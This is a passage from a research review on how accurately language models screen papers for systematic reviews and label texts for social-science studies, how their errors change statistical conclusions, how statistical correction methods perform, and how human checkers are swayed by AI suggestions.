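| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 67% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 85% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 15 models, yet it lost far more relevant papers than GPT-4o, which was among the least accurate. On average, the seven older models lost 49% of the relevant papers and the eight newer ones lost 59%. The newer models seem stricter rather than less capable, since the papers they keep are more often relevant. A team that switches to a newer model without changing its prompt may therefore lose more relevant papers without seeing this in the accuracy figure.

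Huotala and colleagues ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting, which could have made them perform worse. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they ran at a high setting, still lost 56%. They did not test the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and a prompt that favoured inclusion more strongly would presumably have changed the results for all the models.

These losses are much larger than in the Cochrane test, and the labels may explain some of the gap. The software engineering benchmark uses the reviewers' screening decisions, which cover many more papers than a final list of included studies usually does. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, measured recall against both kinds of label in six surgical reviews. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened each paper, and Gemini 1.5 Pro settled their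 disagreements. This system kept 73% of the papers that people had wanted to read in full, but its full-text screening agreed with people on 87% of the papers that ended up in the reviews. Losing a paper that people would have rejected after reading it does no harm, so recall against early decisions can make a filter look worse than it is.

### How much depends on the review

The share of relevant papers lost depended more on the review than on the model. Across the nine models that Huotala and colleagues ran on the full benchmark, that share was 18% in the easiest review and 85% in the hardest. The final recall of Dai and colleagues' system ranged from 69% to 100% even among reviews of the same question, whether surgeons should remove a whole lobe of the lung or only part of it.

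Some of this variation reflects differences between the reviews more than between the models. Two reviews in the software engineering benchmark contained no excluded papers. Others had criteria that nobody can check from a title and abstract, such as the year or place of publication. Where models reject 85% of the papers the reviewers kept, the written criteria may not describe how the reviewers chose them.

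Better criteria help a little. Huotala and colleagues revised the criteria for seven difficult reviews by spelling out abbreviations, splitting compound criteria, removing those that cannot be judged from an abstract and looking up vague terms. The eight newer models lost an average of 88% of the relevant papers in these reviews with the original criteria and 83% with the revised ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, with its losses falling from 89% to 69%.

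Results also got slightly worse when the team asked for a verdict on each criterion and combined the verdicts by rule, instead of asking for an overall decision, though this sounds like good practice. Each model lost about ten more papers on the sample, out of roughly 360. With many criteria, one wrong verdict is enough to exclude a paper.

### How much depends on the wording

Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tested 515 prompts on four medical reviews, using two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mistral Large, all from 2024. They chose reviews that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the answers. This is an advantage over tests on older reviews.

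Average recall was 84%, ranging from 36% for the worst prompt to 99% for the best. Average specificity ranged from 5% to 69%, and the prompts with the highest recall probably kept nearly everything. Prompts that included the review's criteria had better F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall, but short prompts with less information about the review had better recall. A paper that recommends the prompt with the highest F1 score may therefore be recommending one that misses more relevant studies.

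A prompt can also tell the model what to do when an abstract leaves something out. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, told models to assume that a criterion was met unless the abstract clearly contradicted it. In five medical reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept between 90% and 100% of the relevant papers and removed between 62% and 97% of all records. With the same instructions, Qwen 2.5 kept only 77% to 89% of the relevant papers. These percentages are based on small numbers of relevant papers. One review had 18 in its test set, so even keeping all of them would show only that recall is probably above 85%.

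Dai and colleagues studied the papers their system had missed, rewrote the prompt, ran it three times and kept any paper that passed at least once. Recall rose from 87% to 98%. But they measured this on the same six reviews they had used to revise the prompt, so the new figure may be too high, as with any filter tuned on its own audit sample.

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) is one of the few papers to report what happened after such a test. Zabaleta and Lin labelled 2,000 records by hand for a review of automated reviewing and found 52 relevant ones. They then compared combinations of open-weight models that voted on each record, and picked the most precise combination that missed no relevant records in the part of the sample reserved for evaluation. When they applied it to the other 40,981 records, it kept 4,165, and people confirmed that 1,767 of these were relevant.

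The combination discarded 36,816 records. Zabaleta and Lin checked 500 of them at random and found 2 relevant ones, a rate of 0.4%, which they describe as low. Across all the discarded records, that rate implies about 147 missed papers and a recall of 92% (95% interval about 77% to 99%). The filter was still useful because it cut the reading by 90%, but it probably wasn't the perfect filter that the first test suggested.

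### People and models on the same records

Figalová and colleagues, whose two GPT-5.4 runs were an earlier example, compared models with people in a real review. The review is about how gaze conveys meaning in social situations. Screening for this is difficult because many papers on eye movements don't address meaning. A review lead screened all 1,131 records, and four psychology students divided the same records among themselves. The researchers then did seven model runs in March 2026, using the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini.

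| Who screened | Records kept | Known eligible papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Student team | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 records | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, the same again | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
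| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

The best model runs did about as well as the people. The same model did much worse when it received all the records in one file. Figalová and colleagues caution that they cannot say file size caused the difference, because they did not vary the model, date and file size separately. The difference is still a good reason not to rely on a recall figure from someone else's set-up, even when the model has the same name.

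Verification was partial, and the team calls its recall figures "operational" because they cover only the eligible papers that the review found. Four of the nine screenings determined which papers to read in full: the lead's, the students', the first GPT-5.4 run and the Gemini 3 run in files of about 100. If at least one of the four kept a record, the team tried to get the paper. It read 859 papers and judged 316 eligible. Another 63 were unobtainable, and all four screenings had rejected the remaining 209 records, so nobody knows how many of those were eligible.

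The true recall of those four screenings is therefore probably lower than the table shows. If 10 of the 209 rejected records were eligible, the lead's recall would be 80.4%. There is some sign that at least one was eligible. The GPT-5.4 run in groups of 10 kept 13 of the 209, and on a second look the team found two that they could not confidently exclude without reading the paper.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the later runs. If only a later run had kept an eligible paper, that paper could not count in the run's favour, because nobody had read it. The lead alone judged the full texts, which may have helped the lead's own score. Earlier, the lead had also removed 4,160 other records based on their titles, and nobody checked these removals.

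### The same run, different papers

The two matching GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible papers. The first run kept 14 of these and the second kept the other 15, so their recall was almost identical. A reader who saw only the recall figures would think the procedure was highly reproducible.

Models can be at least as consistent as people. Sanghera and colleagues ran each prompt three times and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. With the chosen prompts, the median kappa across reviews was between 0.87 and 1.00, depending on the model, compared with 0.83 for different people screening the same abstracts.

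Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small open model on human decisions from one large review. The model kept 91% of the papers that the human coder had kept, and made the same decisions every time they ran it. This makes the screening repeatable, but running the model again will never recover the other 9%.

### How much people miss

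A filter's recall is hard to judge without knowing how well people would have done. Sanghera and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained screeners found 87% of the relevant papers when working alone and 97% when two people screened each abstract. Their own three researchers did worse on the balanced set, with recall of 72%, 75% and 78%. Like the models, the three had to apply other people's criteria to 23 unfamiliar subjects, which probably put them at a disadvantage compared with the original reviewers.

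In the gaze review, each human screening missed about 17% of the known eligible papers, but together they missed only 6 of the 316. The lead and the students made largely different mistakes. Two runs of GPT-5.4 improved on one run much less:

| Keep a record if either wants it | Eligible papers found | Records to read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and students | 310 (98.1%) | 647 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 (97.2%) | 648 |
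| Lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 310 (98.1%) | 762 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 296 (93.7%) | 648 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 (93.4%) | 820 |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 276 (87.3%) | 548 |

These percentages exclude papers that all four deciding screenings missed, so they are too high for pairs drawn from those four. Even so, the difference between 98.1% and 87.3% is large. A second screener is valuable for finding papers the first one missed, and a second run of the same model finds few of them.

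### Whether the missing papers change the result

Losing some papers may not matter if the review would have reached the same conclusion without them. Dai and colleagues' system missed 16 of the 113 papers that people had included across the six reviews. The missed papers belonged to five of the reviews, and for those five, Dai and colleagues calculated the combined effect of the surgery with and without the missed papers. The results were similar, and no review's overall conclusion changed.

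This is encouraging, but it covers a single surgical question. The two calculations also share most of their papers, so they were bound to be fairly close. In three of the five reviews, the system missed only one or two papers. The hardest test was a review in which it missed 8 of 26. If all the papers in that review had equal weight, leaving out the missed ones would shift the average by 31% of the difference between their average and that of the others, which is small unless the missed papers are unusual.

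Smaller reviews have less protection against missed papers. In 8 of the 23 Cochrane reviews, only two to five papers qualified, so one miss would remove between a fifth and a half of the evidence. A review that describes a field, like the one on gaze, has no combined effect that might change little without the missed paper, and its description leaves that paper out.

### Replacing a screener or adding one

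The best evidence for letting a model work alone comes from the simple task of identifying reports of randomised trials. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 6,377 records on diabetes. Two people had checked every record without seeing the model's answers, making this one of the few tests with a nearly complete set of labels. The model kept all 210 trials and 870 other records. A standard keyword search missed one trial and kept about twice as many records. At the reported price of about $0.0005 per abstract, screening all the records with the model cost a little over three dollars.

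Readers can usually tell from an abstract whether a study is a randomised trial, and Tran and colleagues say the task was relatively simple. On the harder gaze review, GPT-5.4 still matched the lead, who spent nearly 20 hours screening. Running GPT-5.4 in files of about 100 took perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention. If the realistic alternative is one tired person, or no review at all, an unsupervised model is a reasonable choice.

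In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, Sandner, Fontana and colleagues note that Cochrane requires 99% recall from a tool that replaces human screening. They reviewed 11 publications on models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation and found that several approaches exceeded 95% recall, but none consistently reached 99%.

Two people don't reach 99% recall either, which is a fair objection to requiring it of a model. A more serious problem is that 99% recall is hard to prove. To show it with 95% confidence, a model has to keep all of about 300 relevant papers. Tran and colleagues' perfect score on 210 gives a lower limit of 98.3%, and the largest of the Cochrane reviews had only 31 relevant papers. A test therefore has to pool many reviews, but recall varies so much between reviews that the pooled figure is a poor guide to recall in the next one.

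Shared mistakes are another reason not to automate screening fully. The Cochrane pairs and the repeated GPT-5.4 runs show that adding models raises recall less than the individual recall figures suggest, because models miss some of the same papers. If they missed different papers, a team could reach almost any recall by adding more models. Adding a person helps more than adding another model. Figalová and colleagues conclude that models should work under supervision rather than decide exclusions themselves, at least for reviews with difficult concepts.

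The data suggest a practical compromise, in which a model replaces the second screener and people read the full text of every paper that either screener keeps. With the lead as the human screener, this approach found three fewer eligible papers than two human screenings did, for almost the same amount of full-text reading. With the students it found 14 fewer, so it depends on a good first screener. It also saves at most half the screening time, because a person still has to look at every abstract.

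## Replications and simulations: do the study's conclusions survive?

Screening tests measure how many relevant items a model loses, but a study can lose many items and still reach the right conclusion. To check whether conclusions hold, researchers take texts that people have already labelled, have language models relabel them, and rerun the analysis. Nearly all of these tests change only the labels and keep every text in the data.

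### When a labelling test applies to a filter

The results also apply to filters when the label determines whether an item is counted. Suppose a study asks which party's politicians post more uncivil tweets. A model can label every tweet as civil or uncivil, or it can discard the tweets it classifies as civil and leave the researchers to count the rest. Both procedures give the same count for each party, with the same misses and false positives.

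The labelling test matches filtering less closely if people then read the retained tweets and remove the civil ones. The only errors left are the uncivil tweets the model missed, so the result can be better or worse than in the labelling test, where misses and false positives sometimes cancel out.

Results also carry over when the label determines which group an item belongs to, as in a study that compares share prices after good and bad news. They carry over least when a model scores each item, as in essay grading, and the study uses every score.

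### Thirty-seven tasks and 2,361 hypotheses

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these tests. The team collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science data sets, which included party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, with at least five prompts per task. The team dropped texts on which human labellers disagreed, so the human labels they treated as correct were unusually clean.

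They then split each data set in two, by a keyword or by information such as the author's gender, and asked whether a label was more common in one part. This gave 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The table shows the ways the two results could differ, with the error rates of one of the strongest models and one of the smallest.

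| Error | With human labels | With the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | no significant difference | significant difference | 26% | 26% |
| Missed effect (Type II) | significant difference | no significant difference | 32% | 59% |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | significant difference | significant, opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong size (Type M) | significant difference | significant, same direction, different size | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

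The false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses with no significant difference, while the rates of missed effects and wrong signs are shares of the hypotheses with one. Baumann and colleagues add the last two rates together and average the sum with the false positive rate. This gives the paper's headline figures of 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the small Llama model. The average gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, regardless of how common each kind is.

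Labels assigned at random would score about 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance on this measure. But random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time, because they rarely produce any significant difference, so a low false positive rate is weak evidence that a labelling method works.

The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as judging political ideology. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's risk from 37% to 32%. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect with the right sign, its estimate was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

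A conclusion counts as wrong here if it differs from the one based on human labels of the same texts. A second team of annotators would also sometimes reach a different conclusion, and knowing how often would make the 31% easier to interpret.

Researchers can also change a study's conclusions by choosing a different model or prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 70% of the hypotheses. Someone who rewords a filter's prompt until the retained items look interesting could easily get such a result without meaning to.

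### Why borderline results fail most

A few wrong labels can change whether a borderline result is significant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets from one party are uncivil, and 130 of 1,000 from the other. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.036. If a model labels 1,997 of the 2,000 tweets correctly but misses three of the 130, the p-value rises to 0.057 and the difference is no longer significant. If the second party had posted 160 uncivil tweets, the model would have to miss 33 of them, and none of the first party's, to have the same effect.

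Baumann and colleagues found that when the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive close to 70% of the time. Researchers who use a model don't know the human p-value, but they can judge the risk of error from the p-value from the model's labels, since errors also peaked when it was near 0.05.

But errors were still common far from the threshold. Random mistakes rarely overturn a strong result in a large sample, so some of the models' mistakes must have been related to the groups being compared.

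### Why label accuracy predicts so little

In the example, a model led to the wrong conclusion despite being 99.85% accurate, and a much less accurate model could lead to the right one. If the parties had posted 100 and 160 uncivil tweets and a model flipped 10% of all labels at random, it would on average label 180 and 228 tweets as uncivil. That difference is smaller than the true one but still clearly significant, with a p-value of about 0.008.

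Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicted a wrong conclusion. Their measure of label quality was the F1 score.

| Predictor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the test found a significant difference | 57% |
| Task | 21% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10% |
| F1 score | 8% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Prompt style | about 0.1% |

All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variation, so the F1 score accounted for about 1% of the total. That figure probably understates the score's importance, because the regression also included the task, and models score higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. The risk was clearly high when labels were poor, usually above 40% for F1 scores below 0.5.

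Even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The task closest to filtering was sorting tweets into relevant and irrelevant ones, where the risk of a wrong conclusion was 16% even with an F1 score of 0.96. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk, so a criterion that people apply consistently isn't necessarily safe to give to a model.

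On several tasks, the models did worse than labels that had the same F1 score but purely random errors. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) describes a likely reason. In interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, language models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person speaking. A filter with this problem would err differently for different groups of speakers, which is called differential error.

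### Tests with newer models

The models in this large test date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Later replications cover far fewer data sets, but they show that the problem persists.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested models including GPT-5.5 on three political data sets. The first contained tweets by members of the US Congress that people had labelled as civil or uncivil. According to the human labels, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats, after accounting for chamber and gender. All ten combinations of model and prompt gave the opposite result, with Republicans more uncivil, and eight of the ten results were statistically significant. Even the best combination missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and wrongly flagged 16% of the civil ones.

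The five best combinations all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about 10% of the total. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human labels, labelled 182 of them correctly, and its labels reproduced the human result without correction. Adding a different kind of model can evidently help more than adding another large language model, much as adding a human screener does in a literature review.

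The models did better on the other two data sets. In the first, which recorded whether news articles conveyed a political threat, GPT-5.5 with worked examples in its prompt came close to the human estimate of the trend over time, while other models overstated or understated it. In the second, on negative campaign advertisements, the best models matched the human estimate of the effect of incumbency, while others exaggerated it. Without human labels, a researcher could not have known on which data set the models would do badly.

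Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies with eight models. One was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, which had used human grades to estimate an effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing. Grades from all eight models also gave a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

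The other study tested whether Russian state television attributes good economic news to Russian officials more often than bad news. This is closer to filtering because it compares how often items in two groups receive a label. With the original labels from crowd workers, attribution to officials was 24 percentage points more common for good news. Labels from some of the eight models reproduced this result, but with labels from two of them, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, attribution was more common for bad news. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B labeled half of the news items differently.

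Ludwig and colleagues had five language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts per model. They then related the labels to the company's share returns over the next one, five and ten days. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship changed with the model and prompt. Because the headlines had no human labels, the researchers could not tell from this test which model was right. The results also varied substantially when models labelled 10,000 congressional bills by policy area and the researchers related those labels to characteristics of the bills' sponsors.

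*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) contains the best counterargument. The three researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label them. They also labelled the texts themselves, independently and with the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

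| | Humans with each other | Models with humans (all but the oldest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also had the most trouble with texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, the models agreed with one of the humans on 89% of texts when the other two humans agreed with each other, and on 66% when those two disagreed. Clearer instructions helped both the humans and the models. For one study, revised rules raised agreement among the humans from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level.

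Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call model error is ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. That is plausible, so some of the "wrong" conclusions in the replications may be defensible readings of the same material. They suggest calculating a result twice, counting all ambiguous texts first as irrelevant and then as relevant. If 450 of 10,000 comments are clearly relevant and another 100 are arguable, prevalence is between 4.5% and 5.5%.

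But this study compares labels, not the conclusions drawn from them. A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make most of its mistakes in one of the groups being compared. A sample of 100 texts per study is too small to rule that out. Baumann and colleagues also found errors after dropping texts that annotators disagreed on, and ambiguity can't easily explain those errors. However, many of their tasks had only one annotator per text, so no disagreement could be recorded.

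### What human labels repaired

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways to use a limited number of human labels. People labelled random texts, texts the model was least confident about, or texts a second model predicted it would mislabel. The researchers then analysed the human labels alone, substituted them for the model's labels on those texts, or used them to correct the estimate statistically. The last two options also require a model, which the researchers picked at random, by its performance on the human labels, or by defaulting to GPT-4o.

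Substituting human labels for some of the model's labels barely reduced the false positive rate, which stayed between 30% and 38%, because 100 human labels can fix at most 100 errors among thousands of texts. Statistical correction reduced false positives much more. The confidence-based method of Gligorić and colleagues brought them down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably. However, statistical correction raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with substitution. Human labels alone gave about 10% false positives with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, they had the lowest overall risk of any approach, about 20%.

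The paper concludes that 100 human labels are better than 100,000 model labels at preventing false positives. That is true, but random labels also prevent them well, so the achievement is modest. An effect counted as missed if it was significant with human labels on the whole data set but not with the method under test. A small sample will miss many such effects even with accurate labels. If 10% of one party's tweets and 16% of the other's are uncivil, a human sample of 100 tweets would show a significant difference only about one time in seven, while a sample of 1,000 would show it about four times in five. So most of the added misses probably occur because 100 labels are too few to detect many effects. This was not visible in the uncorrected analysis because it treated thousands of unreliable labels as certain.

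How people chose the texts mattered much less than how the researchers used the labels. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample reduced the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Ludwig and colleagues had better results with correction. Trained annotators had already labelled every congressional bill in their data, so the true answer was known. For each combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, the researchers drew 5,000 bills at random, revealed the human labels for 250, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, and their 95% confidence intervals often contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also more precise on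 average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two correction methods on four data sets with four models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each test was repeated 250 times with different random samples. The target was the result of a logistic regression run on expert labels for every text.

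On average, prediction-powered inference came closer to the target than the expert labels alone, however many expert labels there were. Design-based supervised learning usually came even closer, but on a data set about misinformation it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the cause, and agreement between the model and the experts did not predict the failure. With the number of expert labels fixed at 200, 1,000 or 5,000, both methods generally improved as the model labelled more texts.

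Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The regressions on the bills needed fewer labels, probably because each was linear and had a single explanatory variable, while these had four. Researchers correcting a regression with several variables should therefore expect to need at least a few hundred human labels.

### Error rates measured on the wrong group

Human labels can also make an estimate worse if they come from only one of the groups under comparison. Fiedler tested this with judge models that marked other models' answers as correct or incorrect. The two models being judged correspond to the two groups, and their correct answers correspond to the relevant items in a filter.

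He first ran simulations in which one model was truly five points more accurate than the other. In one set, the judge had a Youden's J of 0.3 for the first model's answers and a higher J for the second's. The corrected estimate used the same error rates for both. Its bias grew with the gap in J, and once the gap reached 0.3, the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the raw one. PPI++, which used human labels from both models, stayed fairly accurate throughout.

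Fiedler then compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers. The differences in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma 4 judge | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
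| J for Gemma 3's answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J for Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judgements | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but it came out well behind on the raw judgements and even further behind after the correction with shared error rates. The confidence intervals for both estimates excluded zero.

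The wrong sign was already in the raw judgements, so using the same error rates for both groups did not cause it. With shared error rates, specificity cancels out of the Rogan-Gladen formula, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. As long as J is positive, this correction can enlarge a difference but cannot reverse it. Fiedler's corrected figures match the raw differences divided by the J for Qwen's answers. For the Mistral judge in biology, for example, −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33.

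Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be of much use. For the Mistral judge in biology, it ran from −64 to +53 points. With a J of 0.09, the judge could barely distinguish Gemma 3's correct answers from its incorrect ones. PPI++ estimated a difference with the right sign but about three times too large. It relies mostly on the human labels when a judge is this poor, so an unrepresentative human sample may have caused the error.

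In maths, the intervals for the gap in J included zero for both judges, but using shared error rates still turned a near-zero difference into a significant one of 6 to 9 points.

### When correction is worth the effort

For the uncivil tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared corrected estimates with an analysis of the human labels alone, using human labels for a random tenth of the tweets. Every corrected estimate was close to the true value, but the confidence intervals differed a lot:

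| Estimate of the party difference | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.25 |
| Corrected, best model and prompt | 0.30 |
| Corrected, worst model and prompt | 0.46 |
| Corrected, three open models combined | about 0.25 |

At best, the models added nothing here. The worst combination, which had mislabelled 48% of the tweets, made the interval 84% wider than it would have been without a model.

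Timoneda and Vallejo Vera explain that correction narrows the interval only if the model's error is smaller than the variation in the outcome that the other variables leave unexplained. With a yes-or-no label and no other variables, the model's error rate must be below prevalence × (1 − prevalence). That limit is 25% when half the items are relevant and 4.75% when 5% are. The filter in the running example is wrong on 5.75% of items, which is why the unweighted correction did slightly worse than the human labels alone.

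This probably explains much of the disagreement between the tests. A bill's description usually makes its subject fairly clear, so the models' labels added information, but incivility is harder to judge, and there the labels mostly added noise. Researchers often use filters to find rare items, which makes the limit strict, so they should generally use a weighted method such as PPI++.

In the tests where correction worked, people had also labelled a random sample of the same collection, with every group represented. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that the method fails if people instead label the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest texts.

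## Experiments on the people who check

In most of the replications, people had labelled the texts without seeing a model's answer, so their labels were an independent measure of the model's errors. The labels are no longer independent if people can see the model's verdict while they check, for example in the next column of a spreadsheet. They may then repeat some of the model's errors, and no statistical correction can detect the errors they repeat.

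### When checkers see the model's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The workers read quotes from recorded community conversations, 200 from New York about Covid and vaccination and 200 from Boston about problems in the city. They ticked every theme that applied, from a list of 20 for the New York quotes and 41 for the Boston quotes. Five people labelled each quote.

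A control group saw only the quotes. On the New York quotes, three other groups also saw GPT-4's labels. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list marked as coming from AI, and one as boxes already highlighted in the form. The researchers also tested the unmarked list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4's suggestions on the Boston quotes.

A label counted as correct if at least three of the five people chose it. Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against these labels using the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The filter in the running example has a precision of 46% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 0.58.

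| New York quotes | Control group | Groups that saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average F1 of GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average F1 of Llama | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per quote | 54 | 66 to 91 |

The models' labels were the same throughout, so the whole rise in F1 came from changes in the people's labels. The largest rise was for quotes about health education by community organisations, where GPT-4's F1 went from 0.20 to 0.76. People adopted most of the suggestions despite being told that they came from AI.

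The suggestions also changed what a study would have found. In the control group, only 4 quotes mentioned basing health decisions on data, making it the rarest personal motivation. Among people who saw GPT-4's list, 19 quotes did, which tied it for second most common.

People who saw suggestions felt more confident about the task but did no better on questions that tested their understanding of it. They weren't faster either, although they also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time.

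The task was hard, since the themes were open to interpretation and unassisted workers often disagreed. Specialists might have resisted the suggestions more. The experiment also can't show which labels were better, because someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one that a model suggests. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, an F1 of 0.79 would be a poor measure of how well GPT-4 does on its own.

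### What accepted errors do to a correction

Suppose people can see the filter's decisions when they check a large random sample from the running example. They accept all of the correct decisions and half of the wrong ones.

| | True value | Value the check would give |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 5.75% | 2.9% |
| False omission rate | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| Precision | 46% | 73% |
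| Recall | 80% | 93% |
| Prevalence after correction | 5% | 6.9% |

Recall looks much better because the checkers overlook half of the lost items and count half of the wrongly retained ones as relevant. The corrected prevalence is halfway between the filter's raw figure of 8.75% and the true value, because the correction subtracts only the errors that people noticed.

Comparisons have the same problem. In the public comments example, the true share was 5% in both years. If checkers accepted half of the filter's errors, the corrected figures would be about 7.1% and 6.6%, and half of the filter's false one-point decline would remain.

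### Which errors people accept

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counted, they caught only 31%. A filter's mistakes are usually of this kind, because a filter judges whether an item meets a criterion.

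Every group in this experiment saw AI answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors people would have made unaided. It also tested some obvious ways to make people more careful. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did showing people three wrong answers first instead of three correct ones. When people had to type in the right number after rejecting an answer, they rejected fewer answers, including fewer correct ones. A form that asks checkers to justify each disagreement with the filter might similarly make them disagree less often.

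People who had been more sceptical of AI in an earlier survey were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. This is awkward for research teams, since the people who check a filter are often the ones who chose to use it.

People who read medical images also follow wrong AI suggestions. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality. They would have missed some of these anyway, and the AI improved their accuracy overall, from 69% to 90% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%. Some of that rise must come from better readings, but people who see the same suggestion can also agree on the same mistake. High agreement between checkers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless they worked without seeing the suggestions.

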